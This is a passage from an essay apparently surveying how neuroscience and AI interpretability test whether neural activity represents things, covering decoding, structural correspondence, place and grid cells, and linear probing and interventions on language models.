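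Dreams also fit the definitions less well than ropes do. A sleeper is shown no picture, so Onoo and colleagues set the correct answer to "no stimulus". If the sleeper dreams of a dog, the readout is "dog", and the mismatch makes the dream a misrepresentation by the fourth definition. Onoo and colleagues say that it is not one in the strict sense, which seems right, since a person who imagines a dog in an empty room has made no mistake. If so, misrepresentation requires both that the readout differ from the scene and that the neural activity be supposed to describe the scene. The definitions give no criterion for the second requirement.

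### Recovering pictures from disturbed activations

Onoo and colleagues used artificial networks to test how many different activity patterns yield the same content. They added random noise to the activations that an image caused in a network, then used feature inversion to reconstruct an image from the noisy activations. They measured how much the noise changed the activations by *correlation distance*, which is one minus the correlation between the original and noisy activations. A distance of 0 means a perfect match in pattern, and a distance of 1 means no correlation.

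In the lower layers of VGG19, they could displace the activations by 0.7 and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original. By their formula, a displacement of 0.7 requires noise with about ten times the variance of the activations. They call the largest displacement that still allows recovery the *representation size*.

| Where the noise was added | Representation size |
|---|---|
| VGG19, block 1 | 0.81 |
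| VGG19, block 2 | 0.78 |
| VGG19, block 3 | 0.73 |
| VGG19, block 4 | 0.40 |
| VGG19, block 5 | 0.11 |
| The image's own pixels | 0.32 |

Redundancy explains much of this pattern. The first layer of VGG19 turns an image's 150,528 pixel values into about 3.2 million activations, so many activations depend on the same few pixels. The noise in them is independent, so it largely cancels when the search fits one image to all of them. A layer in the fifth block has only about 100,000 activations, so there are fewer to average over. Onoo and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation where 100 artificial neurons encoded a single number.

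The researchers recovered nearly the whole text from lower layers of two language models, BERT and one version of Meta's OPT, at displacements of up to 0.7. In GPT-2, they did better than chance but did not recover the text accurately. Neither the number of activations per token nor vocabulary size explained the differences between models.

They also found that the eight images VGG19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes than the eight it misclassified, especially in later layers. Four images of random noise had a size of zero in every layer. Onoo and colleagues think this suggests that representation size reflects how well the network has learned an image, but sixteen images is a very small sample. The result for noise may also have come from the readout, because its search used an untrained image-generating network that suppresses fine, irregular detail, and random noise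 is almost entirely made up of such detail.

These experiments show that recovery is robust, but they do not favor this definition over a causal one, because a causal theorist can also say that many noisy versions of a state are about the same thing. The search shows only what an observer can recover from the disturbed activations, which may differ from what the network's later layers would compute from them.

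### Which readout counts

Onoo and colleagues describe their framework as independent of the choice of readout, which makes it too easy to satisfy. A readout could be a lookup table that returns "rope" for the activity caused by one particular rope, "snake" for that caused by one particular snake, and "the Eiffel Tower" for everything else. The table identifies two stimuli correctly, so it meets the capability condition. By the first definition, nearly all of the walker's brain activity would then represent the Eiffel Tower.

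Smoke also meets these definitions. The forestry service's program, which estimates a fire from its plume, is a readout that can tell two fires apart. The smoke therefore counts as representing the fire, and smoke from a machine would count as misrepresenting one, although no part of the smoke has made an error.

One solution is to train the decoder on ordinary perception and then apply it unchanged to unusual cases such as illusions. Cheng and colleagues did this by training their decoders on photographs. A decoder that only matched brain activity to one of two pictures would fail on new photographs, and researchers cannot adjust the decoder to produce the illusion. A surprising output is therefore much better evidence.

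The definition does not select a single readout, though. MindEye and MindEye2 score similarly on seen pictures, but on imagined scenes MindEye scores 82.3 percent and MindEye2 scores 64.8 percent. Two decoders can therefore perform similarly on ordinary perception and differently on the cases the definition was meant to settle. When somebody knows the right answer, as with memorized pictures, one can argue that the better decoder shows what the activity contains and the worse one misses it. That argument fails for a dream the sleeper has forgotten, because nobody can check which decoder is better.

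People with *aphantasia*, who cannot form voluntary mental images, are a harder case. *Seeing Without Seeing* describes a study by Chang and colleagues, who decoded from these people's V1 what they were trying to imagine. A decoder fitted to perception did not beat chance on their attempts at imagery (26.2 percent), although it did for other people (43.9 percent). Judged by a readout fitted to attempts at imagery, V1 represents the content, but a readout fitted to perception gives no evidence that it does, and the people themselves report no image.

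Researchers who fit a decoder to neural activity recorded during perception also assume that misperceptions are rare in the training data. Suppose that someone always sees coiled ropes as snakes, and the researchers label those pictures "rope". The decoder will learn to return "rope" for the activity those pictures evoke, so its output won't reveal the person's mistake.

Another fix is to require that the readout belong to the system. This excludes smoke and the lookup table, and it fits the walker, whose own report was the readout. But many parts of a brain read out the same activity. The walker may jump back while saying "it's only a rope". If each of these readouts counts, the same activity represents both a snake and a rope.

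Treating a report as a content raises another problem. The sound "snake" is about snakes only because of what the word means, so the definition relies on the report's content to explain what the activity represents. A frog's visual signal leads to a flick of the tongue, which has no such content. To write down π(*r*) for the frog, somebody has to decide whether the tongue's movement counts as "food" or as "small, dark, moving object". Onoo and colleagues cite Millikan's account, but their definitions leave out function, which that account depends on.

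### Telling a misrepresentation from a decoder's mistake

Gessell, Geib and De Brigard argue in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* that decoding has trouble identifying errors at all. They start from the same problem as with the apples that were both red and ripe. Suppose all the living things in a set of training pictures are small and all the non-living things are large. One neuroscientist can then train a decoder for "living" and "non-living", and another can use the same data to train an equally accurate one for "small" and "large".

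Suppose a picture of a cow evokes the pattern of neural activity that usually goes with large, non-living things. One neuroscientist could conclude that the brain misrepresented the cow as non-living, and another that it correctly represented the cow as large. To decide whether the brain made an error, they would first need to know what the pattern represents, which is what they were using the decoder to find out.

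An experiment with small and large examples of both living and non-living things would separate size from whether a thing is living. Gessell and colleagues accept this but reply that some other property might still vary along with the one being tested. That is true of any experiment, and it is a reason to test the most plausible alternatives rather than give up.

Their other point is harder to answer. A decoder can misclassify a picture the person saw correctly, or correctly label one the person got wrong. When a decoder returns "snake" for a rope, the cause may be the walker's mistake or noise in the scan. Researchers could compare trials that people answer correctly with trials they get wrong. Gessell and colleagues are skeptical of this because a wrong answer can also come from fatigue, confusion or a slip of the finger. They add that existing studies of this kind use tightly controlled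 tasks with only a few possible answers, but leave open whether the approach could work more widely.

The illusion experiment avoids part of this difficulty. Noise in the decoder would not bias the reconstructed lines toward the direction that people report, or weaken that bias when the drawing has too few lines to produce a strong illusion. Cheng and colleagues therefore have a reason, independent of the decoder's accuracy, to attribute the difference between the reconstruction and the stimulus to the brain. It is still unclear which property the activity represents, because the illusory line is also a boundary between two sets of lines, and the activity might represent a boundary rather than a line.

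## When activity mirrors the structure of the world

Researchers cannot tell from a single pattern of activity whether it represents a line or a boundary, but comparing many patterns gives them more evidence. If the activity represents orientation, for example, then lines tilted by 10 and 20 degrees should evoke more similar patterns than lines tilted by 10 and 80 degrees. Structural accounts of representation build on this kind of match between similarities among patterns and similarities among stimuli.

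### Isomorphism and homomorphism

A *structural correspondence* pairs things in the world with states of a system so that a relation among the things carries over to the states. Suppose a neuron fires faster the farther north the city that someone is thinking about, and write *f*(*x*) for its firing rate when the city is *x*. Then for any two cities,

*x* is at least as far north as *y* ⟹ *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*)

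More generally, let G be a relation between things and R a relation between states. The pairing *f* is a *homomorphism* if, for every *x* and *y*,

G(*x*, *y*) ⟹ R(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))

It is an *isomorphism* if, in addition, every thing has its own state, every state corresponds to a thing, and the converse implication also holds.

Oslo and Helsinki lie at almost the same latitude. If the neuron fires at exactly the same rate for both, the pairing can still be a homomorphism, but it is no longer an isomorphism. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, notes that homomorphisms appeal to some theorists because they allow a representation to be an imperfect copy of what it represents. But a neuron that fired at the same rate for every city would also trivially satisfy the definition of a homomorphism, so researchers have to measure how much structure the pairing preserves.

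The relations among neural states can differ in kind from the relations they mirror in the world. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that only the pattern of relations has to carry over. For example, a neuron can help represent north without any part of it pointing north.

### Newman's objection

A correspondence between neural activity and the world is easy to find if one can choose which elements of each to pair. Williams traces this worry back to at least 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world.

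Suppose a mill, a church and an inn stand along a road from west to east, and a neuron has firing rates of 9, 2 and 5 spikes per second. If we pair the mill with 2, the church with 5 and the inn with 9, the order of the rates from slowest to fastest mirrors the order of the buildings from west to east. Three different temperatures of a kettle could be paired with the buildings in the same way.

A correspondence is even easier to find if we can choose the relation freely. We can pair the mill with 9, the church with 2 and the inn with 5, and define a relation that holds only from 2 to 9, from 5 to 2 and from 5 to 9. It then holds exactly when one place is east of another. The same method works for any relation among any number of things, provided there are at least as many states as things. The existence of a correspondence alone is therefore no evidence about the system.

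In an experiment the pairing is not free, because the inn's state is whatever occurs when someone sees the inn or a model reads its name. But a large system still offers many relations to choose from. Suppose a language model's state contains 4,096 numbers, and a researcher looks for one that rises or falls steadily along a line of five landmarks. Five landmarks can come in 5! = 120 orders. If a number has nothing to do with location, all of these are equally likely, and two of them count as a success:

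2 / 5! = 1/60

About 4,096/60, or 68, of the numbers will therefore order the landmarks correctly by luck. A random direction in activation space has the same 1 in 60 chance of doing so. With ten landmarks, the expected count drops to about 0.002. But a researcher who fits a weighted sum of all 4,096 numbers can usually put thousands of landmarks in any order, just as linear decoders can fit random labels.

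Researchers can guard against such accidents by fixing the relation before they look at the activity, allowing only a simple map, and testing the map on places not used to fit it. A direction that ordered the first five landmarks correctly by luck has a 1 in 120 chance of ordering five new ones correctly.

Even when a match is not accidental, the relation involved may make no difference inside the system. Retinotopy, the map-like layout of early visual cortex, may be an example. Moving the neurons while preserving their connections and responses would not change the signals the rest of the brain receives. Facchin makes this argument about maps in the cortex in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, citing an experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to the part of rats' brains that maps the body. All the rats learned to use the sensors, even when the wiring did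 not follow the map's layout, although they learned faster when it did. The strength of the connection between two neurons is a better candidate for a relation that matters, because changing it changes which neurons fire.

### Comparing similarities and fitting maps

*Representational similarity analysis* tests for a correspondence without fitting a decoder. The researcher calculates how similar the activity is for every pair of items, calculates how similar the items themselves are, and checks whether the two sets of values rank the pairs in the same order. One measure of agreement is Kendall's τ:

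τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

London and Paris are about 340 kilometers apart, Paris and Rome 1,100, and London and Rome 1,430. Suppose the corresponding distances between activity patterns are 2, 5 and 4. London and Paris are the closest pair in both sets, which gives two agreements. The other two pairs are in opposite orders, which gives one disagreement, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. For unrelated rankings, τ averages 0.

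Researchers can instead fit a linear map from the activity to the items' coordinates and test it on new items. This can succeed where similarity analysis fails, because a city's activity pattern also reflects its size, language and other properties. These affect the overall similarity between patterns, whereas a linear map can filter them out. But the map is fitted to the structure that researchers hope to find, so it needs stricter controls.

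### Maps of space in the brain

A *place cell* in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. To decode the rat's position, researchers first record each cell's average firing rate at each location, then apply Bayes' rule. *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay* (2023) uses this formula:

P(*x* | **n**) = *C* P(*x*) [Π<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)<sup>*n*<sub>i</sub></sup>] exp(−τ Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*))

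Here *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of spikes from cell *i* in a window of τ seconds (unrelated to Kendall's τ), *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the cell's average rate at location *x*, and *C* makes the probabilities add up to one. The product raises the probability of locations where the cells that fired usually fire. The exponential lowers the probability of locations where the cells as a group usually fire more.

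Suppose one cell averages 8 spikes per second at the left end of a track and 2 at the right end, and another cell does the reverse. In one window, the first cell fires twice and the second once. The product is 8² × 2 = 128 for the left end and 2² × 8 = 32 for the right. The exponential is the same for both ends, so the left end is four times as probable if the rat visits them equally often.

This kind of decoding can be accurate to within a few centimeters. In *A Developmental Switch in Place Cell Accuracy Coincides with Grid Cell Maturation* (2015), the most common error was 2.5 to 5 centimeters in both adult rats and unweaned pups, although the pups' errors were larger overall.

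Accurate decoding does not show that the cells form a map. The formula uses firing rates that researchers tabulated while tracking the rat, and it would work just as well if each location had an arbitrary code. The evidence for a map comes from relations between the cells. As Williams describes, cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly and fire together. In several models of route planning, the network uses these links to find the shortest path to a goal before the animal moves. Whether rats navigate this way is a causal question, which researchers can investigate by stimulating place cells.

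### Rings and doughnuts

Researchers can find some structures in neural activity without any information about where the animal is. Each *head-direction cell* fires when the animal faces a particular way. When the animal turns a full circle, the cells' activity returns to its starting pattern, so if researchers plot each moment's activity as a point, with one dimension per cell, the points should form a ring.

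*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* (2019) reports such a ring in recordings from mice, both awake and in REM sleep. A common way to check for a ring is *persistent cohomology*, which *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* (2021) describes as thickening the data points and tracking how their overall shape changes. As the points grow, accidental gaps between them close quickly, but the hole in the middle of a real ring stays open much longer.

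*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) used the angle around the ring to estimate where the animal was facing. The cells' responses to this estimated direction matched their responses to the measured one. The ring has to be aligned with the room, but this only requires choosing a starting point and whether angles increase clockwise or counterclockwise. These two choices leave far less room for a chance match than fitting thousands of weights does.

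*Grid cells*, in a region that feeds into the hippocampus, each fire at many places, which form a repeating triangular pattern across the floor. In a group of cells with the same spacing, the activity returns to its starting state when the animal moves one full spacing along a direction in which the pattern repeats. Because there are two independent directions of this kind, the possible states form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Some video games have the same layout, where a character who walks off the right edge of the screen reappears on the left, and one who leaves at the top reappears at the bottom.

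*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* reports a torus in the activity of many hundreds of grid cells recorded together. Movement on the torus matched the animal's path across the floor, and the torus persisted across different environments and in sleep. According to *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024), the two-dimensional torus appears even in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that rhythmic activity in the network plays a key role in producing the torus, while shifting individual spikes by about 100 milliseconds makes little difference.

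The same state recurs at regularly spaced places on the floor, so each point on the torus corresponds to many locations. One group of grid cells therefore cannot by itself determine where the animal is. Because the floor is flat, the cells did not simply copy the torus from the space they track. This makes it less likely that the torus is an artifact of the input and suggests that the circuit imposes its own format.

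The shape of neural activity is not enough to establish what the activity represents. A ring could represent the time of day or the tilt of a bar as well as head direction, and the evidence favors head direction only because the activity moves around the ring as the animal turns. During sleep, the animal's turning is not available for comparison. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025) decodes direction and position from sleeping animals with a model fitted while they were awake, which assumes that the activity represents the same things in both states. This assumption is plausible because the activity keeps its shape during sleep, but the shape does not prove it.

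### Colors, places and dates in language models

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the activations of language models trained only on text mirror relations between colors. The researchers used data in which 51 people had named 330 color samples. The samples' coordinates came from CIELAB, a system in which distance approximates how different two colors look. The researchers put each color word into 366 simple sentences and averaged the resulting activations.

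The similarity analysis covered the 18 most common color words, which form 153 pairs. BERT's best layer reached a correlation (τ) of 0.24, and shuffling the colors left no significant correlation, so the match is real but modest. FastText, an older method that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23. Much of the structure must therefore be available from fairly simple statistics of how people use color words.

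Abdou and colleagues also fitted linear maps to predict each sample's coordinates. For BERT, the share of variance explained was up to 0.76 higher than in a control task with shuffled colors. This test is less informative than it looks, because they represented each sample by averaging the activations for the names that people gave it. With 18 names and hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can send each name almost anywhere. A sample that half the people called "blue" and half "green" would then land between the two, even if the activations for the words were arbitrary. The human answers supply much of the structure, and shuffling the samples removes that structure along with any that comes from BERT. This may be why simple counts of neighboring words also scored 0.70 to 0.72.

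Places and dates allow larger tests. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through Meta's Llama 2 models and fitted ridge regressions from the activations to latitude and longitude or to a date. They measured the share of variance explained on held-out names (*R*²). They also calculated a *proximity error*, the fraction of names whose predictions landed closer to the true location than the right name's prediction did. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

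| Names | *R*² | Proximity error, normal split | Proximity error, whole group held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

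The last column addresses the worry that the geography comes from the probe's training labels and not from the model. Suppose the model had no map, only a separate direction for each country, such as "is in France". A linear probe could give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, and so place each city near the middle of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time, or one state, borough, century, decade or year in the other datasets. A probe made of country labels would have no weight for a country missing from its training data. The error for places in the world more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location,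 since broader labels such as "is in Africa" could produce the same result. The results for dates are stronger, because leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed the error.

Representing time with a single direction assumes that years lie along a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) drops this assumption and looks for smooth functions of the date, or of latitude and longitude, that a linear readout can predict from the activations. The researchers tested a smaller Llama 2 model on 29,503 dated works and 17,381 American places, holding out half of each set, and recovered curved structures for time and space. On a curve, neighboring years are still neighbors, but the straight-line distance between 1950 and 2020 need not reflect the 70 years between them. Whether the activations "mirror time" can therefore depend on whether the researcher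 compares order or distance.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

For some artificial languages, the mathematics of prediction specifies exactly how a good predictor should arrange its internal states, which nobody knows in advance for English. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used this known arrangement to make a much more precise test.

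They trained transformers on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The network receives only the symbols. To predict them as well as possible, an observer must keep track of how probable each hidden state is. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*. If η is the current belief and the observer sees symbol *x*, the new belief is

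η′ = η**T**<sup>(*x*)</sup> / (η**T**<sup>(*x*)</sup>**1**)

Each entry of the table **T**<sup>(*x*)</sup> is the probability of moving from one particular hidden state to another while emitting *x*. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, so dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One simple process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Its hidden state is the kind of digit that comes next.

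| Digits seen so far | 0 comes next | 1 comes next | Random digit comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

After a 1, the observer has just seen either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, which gives the second row.

A belief about three hidden states is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For another three-state process, called Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from a transformer's 64 activations to the correct beliefs, using 20 percent of the inputs, and the map reproduced the fractal on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent all the activations to the center of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the regression.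 The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so an untrained network's ability to give every input its own state does not explain it.

The activations might still reflect only the network's prediction of the next symbol, which is all it was trained to make. Beliefs that share a next-symbol prediction can test this. In the simple process, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before any digits are seen and after a 1 and a 0, but the beliefs differ, and so do the best predictions further ahead. Shai and colleagues used a process with 36 belief states, many of which share a next-symbol prediction. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31. The comparison somewhat favors beliefs, because the map was fitted to them. Still, no map could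 have separated two beliefs if the activations contained only the prediction they share. The structure was missing from the last layer, so the researchers had to combine all the layers to find it.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) derived a prediction that can be tested without a fitted map. They merged the outputs of five independent processes into a single symbol, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. Each process has three hidden states, so beliefs about it vary in two dimensions. A network that tracked the processes separately would need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracked every combination of hidden states would need 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations fell to about 10. A network that tracked every combination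 would have needed 135 to reach the same level.

These languages are far simpler than English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real text. A language model wrote ordinary passages while a program nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The program treated the directions as positions on a ring and occasionally switched from the active one to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a new model from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text. A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction with an *R*² of 0.49. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same passages. Most of the probe's success therefore came from the model's ability to recognize the current direction, which requires no knowledge of the ring.

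To look for the ring, Jerpelea averaged the new model's activations for each of the eight directions, and the averages formed a ring in the correct order. This could have been an artifact, because text just after a switch from direction 2 to direction 3, for example, still contains traces of direction 2, which pull the two averages together. Jerpelea repeated the analysis using only the text before the first switch in each document. The ring was no longer visible in the two main dimensions of the averages, but a circle in the correct order still explained 38 percent of their variance.

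The baseline for that figure is 2/7, or about 29 percent, which is what a circle must explain on average across every possible order. Eight points can vary around their average in seven independent ways, and a circle uses two of them. The circle is therefore a weak feature of the activations, but its order is very unlikely to be due to chance. Eight items can form 7!/2 = 2,520 different rings, and the true one fitted best. Even if Jerpelea had picked the best of the model's 12 layers, the probability of this happening by chance would be at most 12/2,520, or about 0.5 percent. In the control models, the true order ranked near the middle.

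### Do map-like states represent anything?

William Ramsey argued in 2007 that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what it does that makes it one, a demand he called the *job description challenge*. In Morgan's example, saying that a kidney uses "representations" to filter blood adds nothing to an explanation in terms of hormones and tubes. Ramsey thinks maps and models do have a recognizable job, because a system can use them as stand-ins for something else. In one of his examples, a toy car stays on an S-shaped road because a rudder inside it steers by following a groove of the same shape.

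O'Brien and Opie had defined the resemblance in 2004 as one in which physical relations among the parts of one system preserve some of the relations among the parts of another. Gładziejewski added further requirements. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, summarize the resulting account in four conditions, which they illustrate with a rat's map of its surroundings:

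1. **Structural correspondence.** Relations between the cells mirror distances between places.
2. **Action guidance.** The rat finds its way because of this match.
3. **Decouplability.** The rat can also use the map offline, for instance to plan a route.
4. **Error detection.** The rat can discover a mismatch when its behavior fails, and the map then changes.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that this gives content a causal role. Altering the map changes how well it matches the surroundings, which changes the rat's chances of success.

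Morgan objects that simple detectors meet the same kind of conditions. Fruit flies have neurons that fire faster at higher temperatures, which helps the flies avoid extreme heat. The relations among the firing rates therefore mirror the relations among the temperatures. The temperature maintains this match, which guides the fly's behavior. This satisfies the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account, which Morgan considers the best version of the structural view. Ramsey had contrasted structural representations with mere detectors, but Morgan concludes that there is no real difference between them. He adds that even plants contain such structures, so they cannot explain what is distinctive about memory or imagination.

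Facchin reaches a more negative conclusion in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), arguing that some detectors satisfy all four of Gładziejewski's conditions even though detectors only relay causes. The position of a gun's firing pin indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin for that reason, but its position does not represent the trigger. If detectors can meet the conditions, meeting them is not enough to make something a representation.

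Lee and Calder classify this as a *function* objection, one of five types they distinguish. One of their replies is that the difference is a matter of degree. A thermostat's metal strip mirrors a single ordering from cold to hot, whereas a map that supports planning mirrors many relations at once. Another is to accept that a few unusually sophisticated detectors are representations. Either reply means giving up a sharp boundary between maps and detectors, which seems acceptable, since the experiments on colors, places and beliefs also found correspondences that varied widely in richness.

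Segundo-Ortin and Hutto raise a *content* objection. They accept that the resemblance helps the rat but deny that it makes the map *about* anything. People can make true or false claims by comparing two similar things, but that doesn't make either thing a claim about the other. Lee and Calder reply that the map's accuracy helps explain the rat's behavior, because the rat succeeds when the match is good and fails when it is poor. They also distinguish what a map describes from what the rat applies it to. A rat that learned one maze and is now running through another may be using an accurate map of the wrong maze. This distinction allows for error, but it requires a way to establish which maze the map describes, because the map also resembles countless other things. Lee and Calder suggest using the task or a theory of function like Millikan's to settle this.

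The remaining conceptual objection is Bennett and Hacker's *a priori* claim that only whole animals can represent, so it is nonsense to apply the word to parts of the brain. Lee and Calder answer that science often extends a word to new cases when it finds the same pattern there, as when physicists say that atoms, like planets, rotate.

Their other two types of objection are empirical. A *best theory* objection is that equations describing how brain, body and environment change together explain behavior better than representations do. The usual example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that keeps an engine at a steady speed. Lee and Calder think such equations are better seen as a tool for describing neural activity, which could still involve representations. People who raise an *interpretation* objection accept the leading theory but deny that the structures it describes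 are maps in the required sense.

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin makes an argument of this last kind about the brain. He requires a one-to-one pairing between parts of the map and parts of the world. But place cells also respond to odors, touch and the timing of events, so a single cell does not correspond to a single place. Facchin argues that pairing places with whole patterns of activity, as similarity analysis does, also fails because the patterns occur one after another, while the parts of a map must all exist at the same time. He argues that a set of patterns spread over time is an abstraction and cannot be a working part of a brain.

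The one-to-one requirement is stricter than homomorphism, and defenders of structural representation need not accept it. The objection about timing is harder to answer. The most promising reply is that the connections between place cells persist while the activity comes and goes, and determine which patterns can follow which. Facchin doubts that connections can be maps either, because each one helps to store many things. But a connection can serve several purposes and still affect which route the rat takes. If weakening the connections between the cells for two places made the rat avoid the path between them but left its other routes intact, that would be good evidence that the rat was using those connections as a map.

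## Testing whether the system uses what the decoder reads

In an *intervention*, a researcher changes something inside the system, leaves its surroundings alone, and checks whether its behavior changes. For example, a researcher could weaken connections in a rat's brain and observe which routes it then avoids.

A convincing intervention needs a specific prediction. Suppose someone is looking at an unripe apple, and a researcher changes the person's brain activity so that a decoder for ripeness returns "ripe", while decoders for color and size return what they did before. If the activity guides the decision whether to eat the apple, the person should now want to eat it. If the person instead becomes confused or refuses all food, the activity matters for something, but there is little reason to think it represents ripeness, because damage to almost any part of a brain or network can make it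 perform worse.

### Erasing, swapping and adding

Researchers can change the activations of an artificial network as precisely as they can read them. Let **h** be a list of activations and **w** the weights of a linear probe for some property. *Erasing* the property means subtracting the part of **h** that the probe responds to:

**h**′ = **h** − [(**w** · **h**) / ‖**w**‖²] **w**

If **h** is (3, 4) and **w** is (1, 0), removing the component of **h** along **w** leaves (0, 4). The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. If the network then does worse at a task, it was probably using information along that direction. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as *amnesic probing*. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 study's main finding was that a probe's performance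 on a property need not reflect the property's importance to the network's task.

Erasing one direction may not fully remove a property, since a network can encode it along several. Researchers therefore fit a new probe to what remains, erase its direction too, and repeat. Even when no linear probe can decode the property, information about it may remain in a nonlinear format such as exclusive-or.

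Erasing can also remove too much. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines BERT completing a sentence about a man with some children with either "wave" or "waves". "Waves" is correct because the subject, "man", is singular. Suppose a researcher erases the information about singular and plural, and BERT then produces the two forms equally often. The errors could arise because BERT was using that information, or because the erasure also scrambled its information about which noun is the subject.

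*Swapping* gives the network a different value of the property instead of none. The researcher runs it on two inputs that differ in the property, then moves the relevant part of the first input's activations into the second's:

**h**<sub>2</sub>′ = **h**<sub>2</sub> + [(**w** · **h**<sub>1</sub> − **w** · **h**<sub>2</sub>) / ‖**w**‖²] **w**

If the output for the second input shifts toward the output for the first, the moved part contains information the network uses. The new value is at least one the network produces by itself, although it may never occur together with the rest of **h**<sub>2</sub>. A poor choice of layer or token position can make a property look unused when the network does use it.

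*Steering* means adding a direction to a network's activations. The researcher computes a vector **v**, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of behavior, and replaces **h** with **h** + α**v**. This doesn't require a second input at the time of the test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vector that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. They warn that steering can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behavior through a pathway largely unrelated to the one the network normally uses.

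Large values of α can also push the network into states it never enters on its own. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports an example in Chameleon-7B. Erasing a direction lowered accuracy on navigation questions to 34.0 percent, and adding some of it back in the next layer raised accuracy to 42.0 percent. Adding twice as much lowered accuracy to zero because the model no longer produced sensible text.

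Li and colleagues ran an influential early experiment on OthelloGPT, the model trained on lists of Othello moves. They changed its activations until their probes returned a board with one piece's color flipped, and the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the new board. A legal move in Othello has to trap a line of the opponent's pieces, so flipping one piece makes particular moves legal and others illegal. General damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce those specific changes.

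Other interventions have been less reliable. Merullo and colleagues found that adding a certain vector to a language model's activations could change its output from a country to that country's capital, but often had no effect. A vector can therefore work on some inputs even if the model doesn't generally use it for the task.

### Models in which decoding and use come apart

The probe that succeeded at every layer of Chameleon-7B distinguished navigation questions from Boolean logic questions. Navigation questions contain words like "left" and "forward", and logic questions contain words like "True" and "or", so the probe could have succeeded at any layer by detecting vocabulary.

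The researchers then erased the direction that separates the model's average text token from its average image token, although all the questions were text. Erasing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation from 42.0 to 14.4 percent and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6 points. Erasing it at layer 6 or 7 lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points, and erasing it at any of the first five layers lowered it by at most 6. In a separate run, erasing it at layer 20 made no difference. None of the 20 random directions the researchers tried across the first eight layers, scaled to remove as much activity as the real one, had a comparable effect.

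The probe therefore works in far more layers than matter for navigation. It is less clear what the model does with the direction. The navigation questions ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, which has only two possible answers, so 14.4 percent is far below what guessing should achieve. Many of the errors may have been unusable answers rather than mistakes about position. Accuracy did not fall on the logic questions, which also have two possible answers, so the model had not lost a general ability to answer such questions.

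A more direct test of spatial information used only navigation questions and measured whether a linear probe could decode if the final position was ahead of the start or behind it. For Emu3, another model of images and text, the probe was right 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for always giving the more common answer. Emu3 itself answered only 12 to 18 percent of the same questions correctly. The researchers conclude that it has the information but fails to use it. However, the probe worked best at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so the probe might be adding up the steps itself.

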